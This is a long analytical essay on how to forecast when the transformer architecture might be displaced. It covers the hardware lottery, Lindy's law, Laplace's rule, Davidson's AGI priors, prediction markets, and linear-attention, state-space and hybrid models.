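Diffusion models needed another idea as well as more compute. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, showed that the method worked on handwritten digits and on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. The compute required rises with the number of denoising steps, which could be in the thousands, and with the size of the picture. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has 1,024 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) greatly reduced the compute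 required by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture. Stable Diffusion, one of the public image generators of 2022, uses this method, according to *Diffusion-4K* (2025).

Chain-of-thought prompting is a method rather than an architecture. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples of step-by-step reasoning before a question. A 540-billion-parameter model given eight examples set a record on a test of mathematical word problems. Only sufficiently large models benefited, so someone who had tried the method on a small model in 2018 would probably have given up. The starting date is debatable too, since *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier method called "scratchpads", in which models also wrote out intermediate steps.

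In the table's fourth column, lags shorten from about twenty years to between three and seven. Most of that apparent trend disappears in the last column, where lags range from 17 to 32 years in no clear order. Comparing Wissner-Gross's 18 years with the transformer's three would therefore mix two ways of counting.

Recent successes also understate how long ideas take to succeed, because slower ideas from the same years have not had enough time. Suppose that ideas take 5, 15 or 25 years to succeed, with equal probability. Of those published since 2015, only the five-year ones could have succeeded by 2026. The average lag among these successes would be 5 years, although the true average for all ideas is 15.

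Choosing cases by the date of the breakthrough, as in the table, avoids part of this problem. If a design from 1995 had taken over image generation in 2022, the table would include it. Lags have probably become shorter for named designs, but the evidence is five cases that aren't a random sample. A design from 2016 could still become dominant in 2036.

### Chips and software built for another design

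An idea can fail because it doesn't suit the available machines, even when the data exists and the compute is affordable. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning itself. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers did not widely accept it for another three decades. An ordinary processor of the time worked through instructions one by one and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which quickly overloaded that channel. Graphics chips could do many of these multiplications at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000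 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software also slowed the adoption of neural networks. AI students in the 1980s were expected to master LISP or Prolog, which suited the logical rules of expert systems. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and convenient tools for building them became common only after 2000.

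Hooker thinks the problem may be getting worse as chips become more specialized. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, were meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips, which are optimized for multiplying matrices. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have become dominant on more suitable hardware, because an idea that failed because of its hardware looks much like a worse idea. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

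### Whether the next lag will be shorter

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the next design will spread quickly. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which AI companies have already done. If someone invents a better design in 2030, a leading laboratory could soon give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

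The arithmetic partly supports him. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could repeat GPT-3's training in about two hours. But OpenAI had scaled the transformer up to GPT-3 by May 2020, and ChatGPT came out two and a half years later. Developers used some of that time to learn how to train a text predictor to follow instructions. A new design might need similar work, which more chips would not necessarily speed up.

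A design unlike the transformer might also run badly on chips bought for transformers. Suppose a cluster can complete a transformer training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times GPT-3's, in a month. A run of the same size with the new design would take almost ten months if it used the chips a tenth as efficiently, and about eight years if it used them a hundredth as efficiently. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

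The company could order new chips, which Hooker estimates take two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. A firm that spends billions on data centres can afford that. Persuading chip makers is harder, because they want evidence that a design will still be in use years later, and its inventors may need the chips to produce that evidence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

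Inventors can also avoid waiting for new hardware by choosing designs that fit existing chips, as Vaswani and colleagues did when they dropped recurrence. Alexander's short lag is therefore plausible for a successor that also relies on multiplying large matrices. For a design that needs different hardware, a lag of five to ten years seems more realistic, and it could be much longer if nobody pays for the chips.

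### Dating a design for the 2040s

If the next advance as large as the transformer comes in about 2035, as Alexander's rule implies, and the lag is three to seven years, the new design would become dominant between 2038 and 2042.

If a new design becomes dominant in 2045, Wissner-Gross's six lags would put its origin in 2020, 2022, 2025, 2028, 2031 or 2035. The recent lags of three to seven years would put it between 2038 and 2042. Three of the first six dates have already passed, so a successor that dominates in the mid-2040s may already have been published, though the odds are probably less than even. A successor that dominates by 2030 would have to be published by about the end of 2027, unless it spread faster than anything in the table.

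Even if the paper introducing the next dominant architecture already exists, it is hard to identify. In 2015, diffusion models were one of many methods for generating small, blurry pictures, and their early results gave forecasters little reason to expect them to become dominant within seven years.

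## What probability does so short a record support?

A forecaster who knows only when past shifts happened can still calculate the chance of another within twenty years. For the window from the end of 2026 to the end of 2046, the usual methods give answers from about 5% to 98%. Part of the spread arises because the methods estimate the chances of different events, and the rest because a rate is hard to estimate from a handful of events.

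### Shifts at a constant rate

The simplest method assumes that shifts come at random, at the same average rate r in every year, and that no shift makes the next one more or less likely. The chance of going t years without a shift is then exp(−rt), so the chance of at least one in twenty years is

P = 1 − exp(−20r)

The three paradigm shifts that Vasant Dhar identifies all fall in the 70 years since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The average rate, r, is therefore 3/70 per year, or about one shift every 23 years. At that rate, the chance of another shift by 2046 is 1 − exp(−20r), or 58%. Other counts from the same history give very different answers.

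| Events counted | Period | Average gap | Chance of at least one more in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, from hand-written rules to learning from data | 70 years | 70 years | 25% |
| Dhar's three paradigm shifts | 70 years | 23 years | 58% |
| Five shifts: multi-layer networks, deep learning, the transformer, human feedback, reasoning | 70 years | 14 years | 76% |
| The transformer alone | 16 years, from 2010 | 16 years | 71% |
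| Three shifts: the transformer, human feedback, reasoning | 16 years, from 2010 | 5 years | 98% |

The 98% is mostly a forecast that developers will change their training methods again, which hardly anyone disputes. It also depends on starting the clock in 2010, just as a busy period began. Applied to the same list of landmarks at the start of 2010, the formula would have found one shift in 54 years and given a 31% chance of another by 2030. Four came within fifteen years. (A real forecaster in 2010 would have had a different list.)

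Even if everyone agreed on what to count, three events provide little information about the underlying rate. If the true average were three shifts per 70 years, one in five 70-year histories would contain one shift or none, and nearly as many would contain five or more. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the count alone whether shifts come every 14 years or every 50.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how to include this uncertainty in the forecast. It uses a prior (a distribution of belief before seeing the data) that doesn't depend on whether one measures time in days or decades. After S events in T years, belief about the rate follows a gamma distribution with shape S and mean S/T. For three shifts in 70 years, the 80% interval for the rate runs from one shift every 64 years to one every 13, which puts the chance of a shift by 2046 between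 27% and 78%. With five shifts, that range narrows to between 50% and 90%.

Averaging over all the possible rates gives a single figure. The chance of no event in the next t years is

P(none) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

For three shifts in 70 years, the probability of no shift in the next 20 is (90/70)^(−3) = 0.47, so the chance of at least one is 53% instead of 58%. Five shifts in 70 years give 72% instead of 76%, and the three since 2010 give 91% instead of 98%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one to the number of shifts, S, when the forecaster has chosen the starting date independently of the events, as with 1956. That raises the estimates from the two longer records to 63% and 78%.

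These adjustments matter because the record is small. One of their examples concerns earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. With the last three earthquakes, their prior gives a 38% chance of 7.5 quiet years, while Laplace's older rule (explained below), applied month by month, gives 24%. With the last 14, which go back to 1906, the figures are 44% and 40%. The record for AI is still about as short as the three-earthquake one.

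Shifts in AI may not be independent either. New designs in Spiro's catalogue of architectures came in bursts, and if major shifts do the same, long stretches without one are more common than a constant rate implies. The chance of at least one shift in a given twenty years would then be somewhat lower than in the table.

### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

Lindy's law requires no count at all, only the age of the thing in question. Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, took the name from a New York delicatessen where, according to an old magazine story, people predicted how long comedians' careers would last. In the version that uses medians, something aged a has an even chance of lasting another a years, and

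P(end within t years | age a) = t/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance that its era ends within twenty years is 20/(9 + 20), or 69%. There is a 25% chance that it ends within three years and a 25% chance that it lasts more than 27. Deep learning, counted from 2010, was sixteen years old, so its chance of ending within twenty years is 20/(16 + 20), or 56%. There is a 25% chance that it ends within about 5 years and a 25% chance that it lasts more than 48.

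The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he knew little about East–West relations, but he knew that the wall was eight years old and that he hadn't timed his holiday to see it built or taken down. He could therefore treat his visit as a random moment in the wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. When a quarter of the wall's life has passed, its future is three times as long as its past, and when three quarters have passed, its future is a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20.

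The same reasoning gives a general formula. The wall lasts more than t further years only if the eight years so far are less than 8/(8 + t) of its whole life. If the visit is equally likely to fall at any point in that life, the probability of this is 8/(8 + t), and the probability that the wall ends sooner is t/(8 + t).

Gott later used a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. He applied it to the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his first paper on the method appeared in 1993. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that by 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges, and that about 94% of the 313 world leaders in office in 1993 had left power within theirs. But these ranges are so wide that few outcomes fall outside them. For the transformer, the range would run from about 12 weeks to 351 years.

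The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that these successes don't support Gott's forecasts for individual things. About half the plays in a random sample are, trivially, in the first half of their runs, but this doesn't give a play that has run for forty years an even chance of running for another forty. A forecaster who knows the age should take whatever distribution of total lifetimes seemed reasonable beforehand, remove the lifetimes already exceeded, and rescale the rest, and the random-moment argument adds nothing to this procedure.

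To make the point in 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, picked the six that were over ten, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Lindy's law gives each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

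Gott accepts that the rule has limits. He says that nobody should use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin, and that records of lifespans are a better guide where they exist. People aren't asking about the transformer at a random moment either. Few asked in 2018 how long it would last, and they ask now because it has become very important. If people pay most attention to a design in the middle or late part of its dominance, an estimate based on its age will overstate how much time it has left. It is hard to say how large this bias is.

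Still, AI architectures are more like the Berlin Wall than like dogs, because the only lifespans on record are those of a couple of displaced designs, too few to estimate how long an architecture typically lasts. Even Caves recommends Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale. The rule corresponds to a prior in which the probability density of total lifetimes is inversely proportional to the square of the lifetime.

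Ord gives another reason to take the rule seriously that doesn't involve random visits. Suppose that the transformer has the same chance of being displaced every year, and that a forecaster in 2017 thought 2% and 30% equally likely values for it. The transformer had a 4% chance of surviving nine years at the 30% rate and an 83% chance at the 2% rate. Having seen it survive, the forecaster should now put about 95% on the lower value. The expected yearly chance therefore drops from 16% to about 3%, even if the transformer has become no harder to replace. If the forecaster had started by thinking all rates from zero up to some maximum equally likely, the result for long survival times would be Lindy's law.

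Lindy's law gives the transformer a 10% chance of lasting more than 81 further years. This long tail depends on allowing yearly replacement rates very close to zero. Somebody sure that the yearly chance of replacement is at least 5% should put the chance of lasting that long at no more than 2%. The tail is also so heavy that the distribution has no finite average, which is one reason to quote the median and the quartiles.

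### Alexander's 25%

The best-known use of the rule for AI is in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, where Scott Alexander argues against the view that AGI must be far away because language models can't reach it and a new paradigm is needed. He takes the 25% points of the two distributions above, which are three years for an advance as large as the transformer and about five for one as large as deep learning. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance of either size should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who expect language models to get there on their own think it will arrive.

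Alexander's arithmetic is right, and it is a valid reply to anyone who takes "needs a new paradigm" to mean "not for decades". But the same distributions give equal chances to waits of more than 27 and more than 48 years. He mentions the heavy tail but quotes probabilities only for the early end. He also calls the law a useful upper bound on the wait, but that depends on his separate expectation that progress will speed up.

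LeCun and other sceptics think AGI requires a new approach, but the next one may not be enough. If an advance as large as the transformer has an even chance of being enough, the 25% becomes about 12%, and allowing time to scale up the new method would lower it further.

### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's priors

In the early 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a fixed but unknown chance of success on each trial and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After N trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is then 1/(N + 2). This equals the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

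*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, starts from this rule. Its subject is AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone would reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note on how much effort was going into AI research and whether it had produced AGI yet.

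By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success in building AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson doesn't believe this figure. The same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Sevilla and Erdil's formula removes this dependence on trial length. When no events have occurred yet, they add one imaginary success, and the chance of none in the next t years becomes T/(T + t), which is Lindy's law again. Their formula is still as optimistic about new ventures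 as Laplace's rule.

Davidson's solution is to make the forecaster choose four inputs.

- The *first-trial probability*, written 1/X, is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* controls how fast belief responds to failure. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the next trial's chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one.
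- The *start date* marks when failures begin to count as evidence. He mostly uses 1956.
- The *definition of a trial* is at first a calendar year.

With one virtual success, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over m more trials gives

P(none in m trials after n failures) = (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1)

Setting X = 2, n = 64 and m = 16 gives Laplace's 65/81. Davidson chooses X = 300, which gives a 363/379 chance of no AGI by 2036, and so a 4% chance of AGI by then. If AGI by his definition has not arrived by the end of 2026, the forecaster can repeat the calculation with n = 70 and m = 20.

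| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2046, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2% |

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, decades of failure lower it only to 1/370. The field's failures so far therefore can't justify a very low probability of AGI. As Davidson points out, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 mostly reflects a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

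### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson derives his range for the first-trial probability, 1/1,000 to 1/100, from four reference classes, and he considers all four arguments fairly weak.

The class he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusts for the failed projects the list leaves out. A 25% chance of success in a century of effort corresponds to a first-year probability of 1/300, and an even chance in 50 years to 1/50.

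Davidson limits the yearly probability of AGI by comparing it with technologies that changed the nature of work and society. He assumes that history contains two such events, adjusts for how much faster technology has advanced in recent times, and gets a probability below 1/130 a year. He also considers the other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, the method would predict several such technologies every decade, which is implausible, so he keeps the figure below 1/100. His last comparison is with famous mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is solved each year. This comparison has the best data, but AGI is not much like a conjecture.

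Davidson doesn't apply his formula to architectures, for which the evidence would be different, but it still shows how much the result would depend on the starting belief, represented by X. The transformer has gone n = 9 years without being displaced, so the chance that another design displaces it within twenty years is 20/(X + 28). Laplace's X = 2 gives 67%, close to the figure from Lindy's law. Someone who thought in 2017 that a new standard design had an even chance of lasting about 19 years would choose X = 20 and get 42%. X = 100 gives 16%. Nine years of survival aren't enough to settle which of these starting beliefs was best.

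### More researchers and harder problems

A calendar-year model gives 1960, when only a few laboratories worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. Davidson therefore tries another definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. This definition assumes that progress gets harder, since a trial takes one more researcher-year when the total is 100 and 100 more when the total is 10,000.

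Under this definition, a field whose workforce grows by a steady percentage gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as normal, which is how fast American research effort grew between 1930 and 2014. His preferred measure of AI research, the number of peer-reviewed papers, grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 trials. The 64 years to 2020 become 160 trials and the next 16 become 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. The same calculation gives nearly 10% for the period from 2026 to 2046.

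That result depends on continued growth. At 11% a year, the total amount of AI research ever done would grow about eightfold in twenty years. If the number of researchers stopped growing in 2026, the total would only about triple, and there would be roughly half as many trials. A forecaster who expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves would count more trials.

A third definition counts each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial. Davidson used two scenarios for 2036, with the largest run costing $100 million or $100 billion, and got a central estimate of about 15%, which he later lowered to 13%. Developers passed $100 million more than a decade early, so on this definition the trials have come faster than in his cautious scenario.

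Davidson combines the three definitions, gives 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and reduces the weight of versions in which AGI was likely before 2020. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the probability in his final distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and 20% in 2100.

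The same two pressures affect the count of past shifts. Alexander assumes they roughly cancel out, but nobody has measured whether they do. For Dhar's three shifts, doubling the past rate would raise the twenty-year chance from 58% to 82%, and halving it would lower the chance to 35%. If the pressures fail to cancel out by that much, the uncertainty this adds is about as large as the uncertainty from having a sample of only three.

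### Identical trials

All these models give every trial the same chance of success, which Davidson admits is unrealistic. One objection in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that improving technology should make AGI more likely over time. AGI may also require several separate breakthroughs, in which case success in the first few years was almost impossible.

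Davidson tested this with versions in which researchers have to achieve several things, independently or one after another. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises to a peak and slowly falls. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. Requiring two independent achievements raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The change is small because the model's only information about the state of AI is that the work is unfinished, so one step might remain or ninety-nine.

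The rate of architectural shifts could vary more sharply. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, but will quickly try existing alternatives if that improvement stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a shift is 2% a year while scaling works and 20% a year once it fails. Over the next twenty years, the chance of a shift is then 33% if scaling works throughout and 91% if it fails after ten years. An average from past decades can't show which case applies, so a forecaster needs evidence about the transformer itself.

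### How ignorant is the forecaster?

Laplace's uniform prior has strong consequences, though it is often presented as a neutral description of ignorance. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it makes a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Very low rates are common in practice because many things, such as research projects as ambitious as AGI, succeed only in rare circumstances.

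A forecaster also does worse by ignoring what is known. The White Sox, a Chicago baseball team, won the World Series in 1917 and not again until 2005. In 1996 Lindy's law gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, because nine years is short compared with a 79-year drought. But a team's players, managers and owners change much faster than once in 79 years. Caves calculates that the chance would have been 26% if each of 30 teams had been equally likely to win every year. Ord, who is more sympathetic to Gott's argument, agrees that it depends on "knowing exactly nothing" and that further information will usually change the answer.

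New AI architectures since 2015 have taken three to seven years to go from first paper to dominance, and a challenger to the transformer would have to become visible well before it won. Lindy's law gives the transformer a 10% chance of losing its place within one year, which is too high unless a rival is already spreading fast. The 25% chance it gives for three years is doubtful for the same reason. These objections apply only to when a new design becomes dominant, and one could still be published next month.

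There is less evidence about long lifespans. Backpropagation has lasted forty years, so a component of AI can survive for decades. It is unknown whether a whole architecture can, since the transformer may already have been the standard for language longer than the LSTM was.

Davidson's model deliberately leaves out even more. It contains no information about how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 he listed this as a reason to think its near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI. Since then, the same omission has become a reason to think them too low. With X = 300, the yearly chance fell from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 at the end of 2026. Language models went from GPT-3 to systems that some researchers already call AGI in that time, but those years enter the model only as six more failures to develop AGI. Its 5% chance by 2046 is a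 reasonable starting estimate that needs adjusting for the progress it leaves out.

### A few years to about fifty

To get dates instead of probabilities, the forecaster can solve the formulas for the time it takes the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. These waiting times are in years from 2026.

| Method | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, five shifts in 70 years | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
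| Constant rate, three shifts in 70 years | 2.5 | 7 | 16 | 32 | 54 |
| Lindy's law, transformer aged 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Lindy's law, deep learning aged 16 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 144 |

Applying the simplest formula to Dhar's three shifts gives an 80% interval of two and a half to 54 years. Lindy's law for deep learning gives almost the same range, 5 to 48 years, as its middle 50% interval. Someone with no opinion about language models could therefore correctly use the record to answer "anywhere from a few years to about fifty".

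A longer history would narrow the range of dates for the next shift less than one might expect. Even if the forecaster knew for certain that shifts come at a constant average rate of three every 70 years, the wait for the next one would still be random, and the 90% date would be about 22 times as far away as the 10% date.

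## Is the transformer about to be replaced?

A new design will almost certainly not replace the transformer in 2026. But developers have already removed most of the ordinary attention from some very large language models, and people disagree about whether these models are still transformers.

### A wager due on 1 January 2027

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

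Rush explained his side of the bet on Stanford's CS224U podcast (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way and that code from 2017 would still roughly work. He hoped a small laboratory would produce something radically different, but he told the host, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies plan very large training runs years ahead and avoid risky changes, and chip makers then build hardware for whatever already works. By October 2026 he had less than three months left, and as far as outsiders know, every leading language model still used attention.

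Forecasters on two public sites gave Frankle very different odds. On Metaculus, the estimate for *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (will_aldred and elifland, 2024) rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% in November 2025. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price in *Is attention all you need?* was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

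Going by the wording, Frankle's side should have had a higher probability on Manifold than on Metaculus, because Manifold copied the wager's phrase "Transformer-like", which covers more designs than the "transformer models" in the Metaculus question. But the Manifold market doesn't define the phrase. One trader asked about hybrids, which combine attention with something else, and another complained that the wager's page had no details. Suppose traders saw a 60% chance that a hybrid would be leading in January 2027, and a 50% chance that the judge would then rule against Frankle. They would price his side at 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, even if they were certain that the leading model would use attention.

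Weak incentives probably explain some of the rest. Someone who bought Frankle's side at 64 in April 2026 would make 56% by January if he won, but only in play money. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, and just 19 of them had answered.

Defining the architecture precisely doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components that a transformer-like model must have, yet its traders put the chance that the model will be transformer-like at 63%. Traders in Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gave transformers an 85% chance of staying dominant through 2027. The gap between the two estimates means very little because one market had ten traders and the other had six.

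### Long inputs and fixed weights

The cost of attention grows with the square of the input's length, so it matters much more for long inputs than for short ones. A typical transformer with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. Running one token through its weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, however long the text is. Comparing that token with n earlier ones takes about

4 × 8,192 × 80 × n ≈ 2.6 million × n FLOP

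At 1,000 tokens, the comparisons add about 2% to the work. At 53,000 they double it, and at a million they make it about 20 times as large. This quadratic growth therefore mattered little when people asked chatbots short questions, but it adds a lot of computation when an agent works through a large body of code for hours.

Long inputs also require a lot of memory. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the same model typically stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. That comes to about 330 kilobytes per token, or 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a similar figure, 320 gigabytes, and notes that most hardware can't hold that much.

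The same essay cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the time needed to compute attention must grow quadratically with the length of the input, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof applies only to attention, so a network that computes something else can take less time, but it would also have to work as well to replace the transformer.

A second complaint is that a language model's weights do not change after deployment. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but the conversation leaves the network unchanged. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, also points out how much experience machines need. Its author needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and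 billions in simulation. The gap is enormous, even though the comparison is a little unfair because a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson.

Steven Byrnes bases much of his case for a new paradigm on *continual learning*, or learning on the job. People can enter an unfamiliar field and build up knowledge over years until they can do things nobody taught them. A model with fixed weights has to fit everything new into its input, which has limited space.

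Developers could in principle keep training a transformer after release. But the same weights store many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old ones. Each customer might also need a separate copy, and the developer would have to keep testing a model that keeps changing. A better training method might solve these problems without a new architecture.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on unfamiliar tasks over a month of working for customers, with the same underlying model throughout. This would test for progress here, but an agent might manage it just by keeping good notes, so success would not prove that its weights had changed.

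### Replacing attention with a running summary

In an attention layer, the network turns each token into a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The query works like a search term and the keys like labels on the earlier tokens. The layer scores how well the query matches each key, then mixes the values, giving more weight to those with better matches. An ordinary transformer puts each score through an exponential function before mixing the values, so it has to keep all the earlier keys and values and go through them again for every new token.

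*Linear attention* leaves out the exponential. The output for token t is then the sum of v(i) × (k(i) · q(t)) over the tokens so far, where q, k and v are the query, key and value. The query is the same in every term, so the network can add up everything else in advance in a table, S, and apply the query once:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

output(t) = S(t)q(t)

If each key and each value has 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The work for each new token also stays the same, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

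The drawback is that one small table has to hold the whole text. At most 128 keys of this size can be completely distinct (at right angles to one another). With more tokens than that, a search for one value also brings back parts of others. The model may therefore misstate a phone number from page 3 of a long contract.

*State-space models* came from the mathematics of systems that change over time, but recent versions use almost the same formula. The widely used Mamba-2 multiplies S(t − 1) by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new token. The network computes this factor from the token, so it can learn to forget a topic when the text changes subject. The newer designs only multiply and add between steps, which lets chips process many steps in parallel during training. An LSTM applies a more complicated function at every step, so it has to process a text one word at a time.

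In mid-2023 Gwern, a writer who catalogues attempts to avoid attention's quadratic scaling, judged that none had superseded the standard transformer. Models without ordinary attention have since grown larger, mostly by borrowing from transformers. According to Latent Space, the RWKV project announced a 32-billion-parameter model at the end of 2024, made by putting linear attention into Alibaba's Qwen. The project converted a 72-billion-parameter version in 2025. That year the start-up Manifest AI released a 3-billion-parameter coding model using its own design, Power Retention. The company's Jacob Buckman discussed the design in TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*.

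Newer designs are much smaller. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that the company Pathway presented in August 2026. It scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and Pathway says it is cheap to run. But the largest language models had nearly solved that test by then, and a score at this scale is little evidence of how the design would perform with a thousand times as many parameters.

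### Hybrids, and what counts as a replacement

Hybrid models use a running summary in most layers and keep ordinary attention in a few so that they can still look up exact details. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses ordinary attention in one layer out of four. The same ratio would cut the memory that the 70-billion-parameter example needs for a million tokens from 330 gigabytes to about 80. The computation in the remaining attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length.

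The Frontair View's *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is* describes two large examples. AI21's Jamba 1.5, from 2024, has 398 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron-H, from 2025, replaces 92% of the attention layers with Mamba-2. It produces text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers and does at least as well on standard benchmarks. The comparison is with transformers that other companies trained, so differences in data and training could account for part of the gain in accuracy.

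By early 2026, hybrids had reached the size of the largest open models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten releases from January and February. Three of them mix linear and ordinary attention: Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, which has a trillion parameters.

By contrast, the Chinese company MiniMax built a 456-billion-parameter hybrid in January 2025 but returned to ordinary attention in all layers for its M2 model that October. Its engineers had found that hybrids that matched ordinary attention on standard tests did worse on harder reasoning, and that the weakness appeared only at larger scale. M2.5, another of Raschka's ten, kept ordinary attention.

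Developers can also keep attention and make fewer comparisons. In DeepSeek's *sparse attention*, a small component that needs little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation runs only on the highest-scoring ones. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that this allowed DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices. The scoring step still compares each token with the whole text. Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims to have eliminated that computation as well, but nobody has verified this. The data firm Appen did find near-perfect retrieval from inputs of 12 million tokens. But Subquadratic has conceded that it did not train its model from scratch, and a former OpenAI researcher thinks the model is almost surely an existing open one with sparse attention added.

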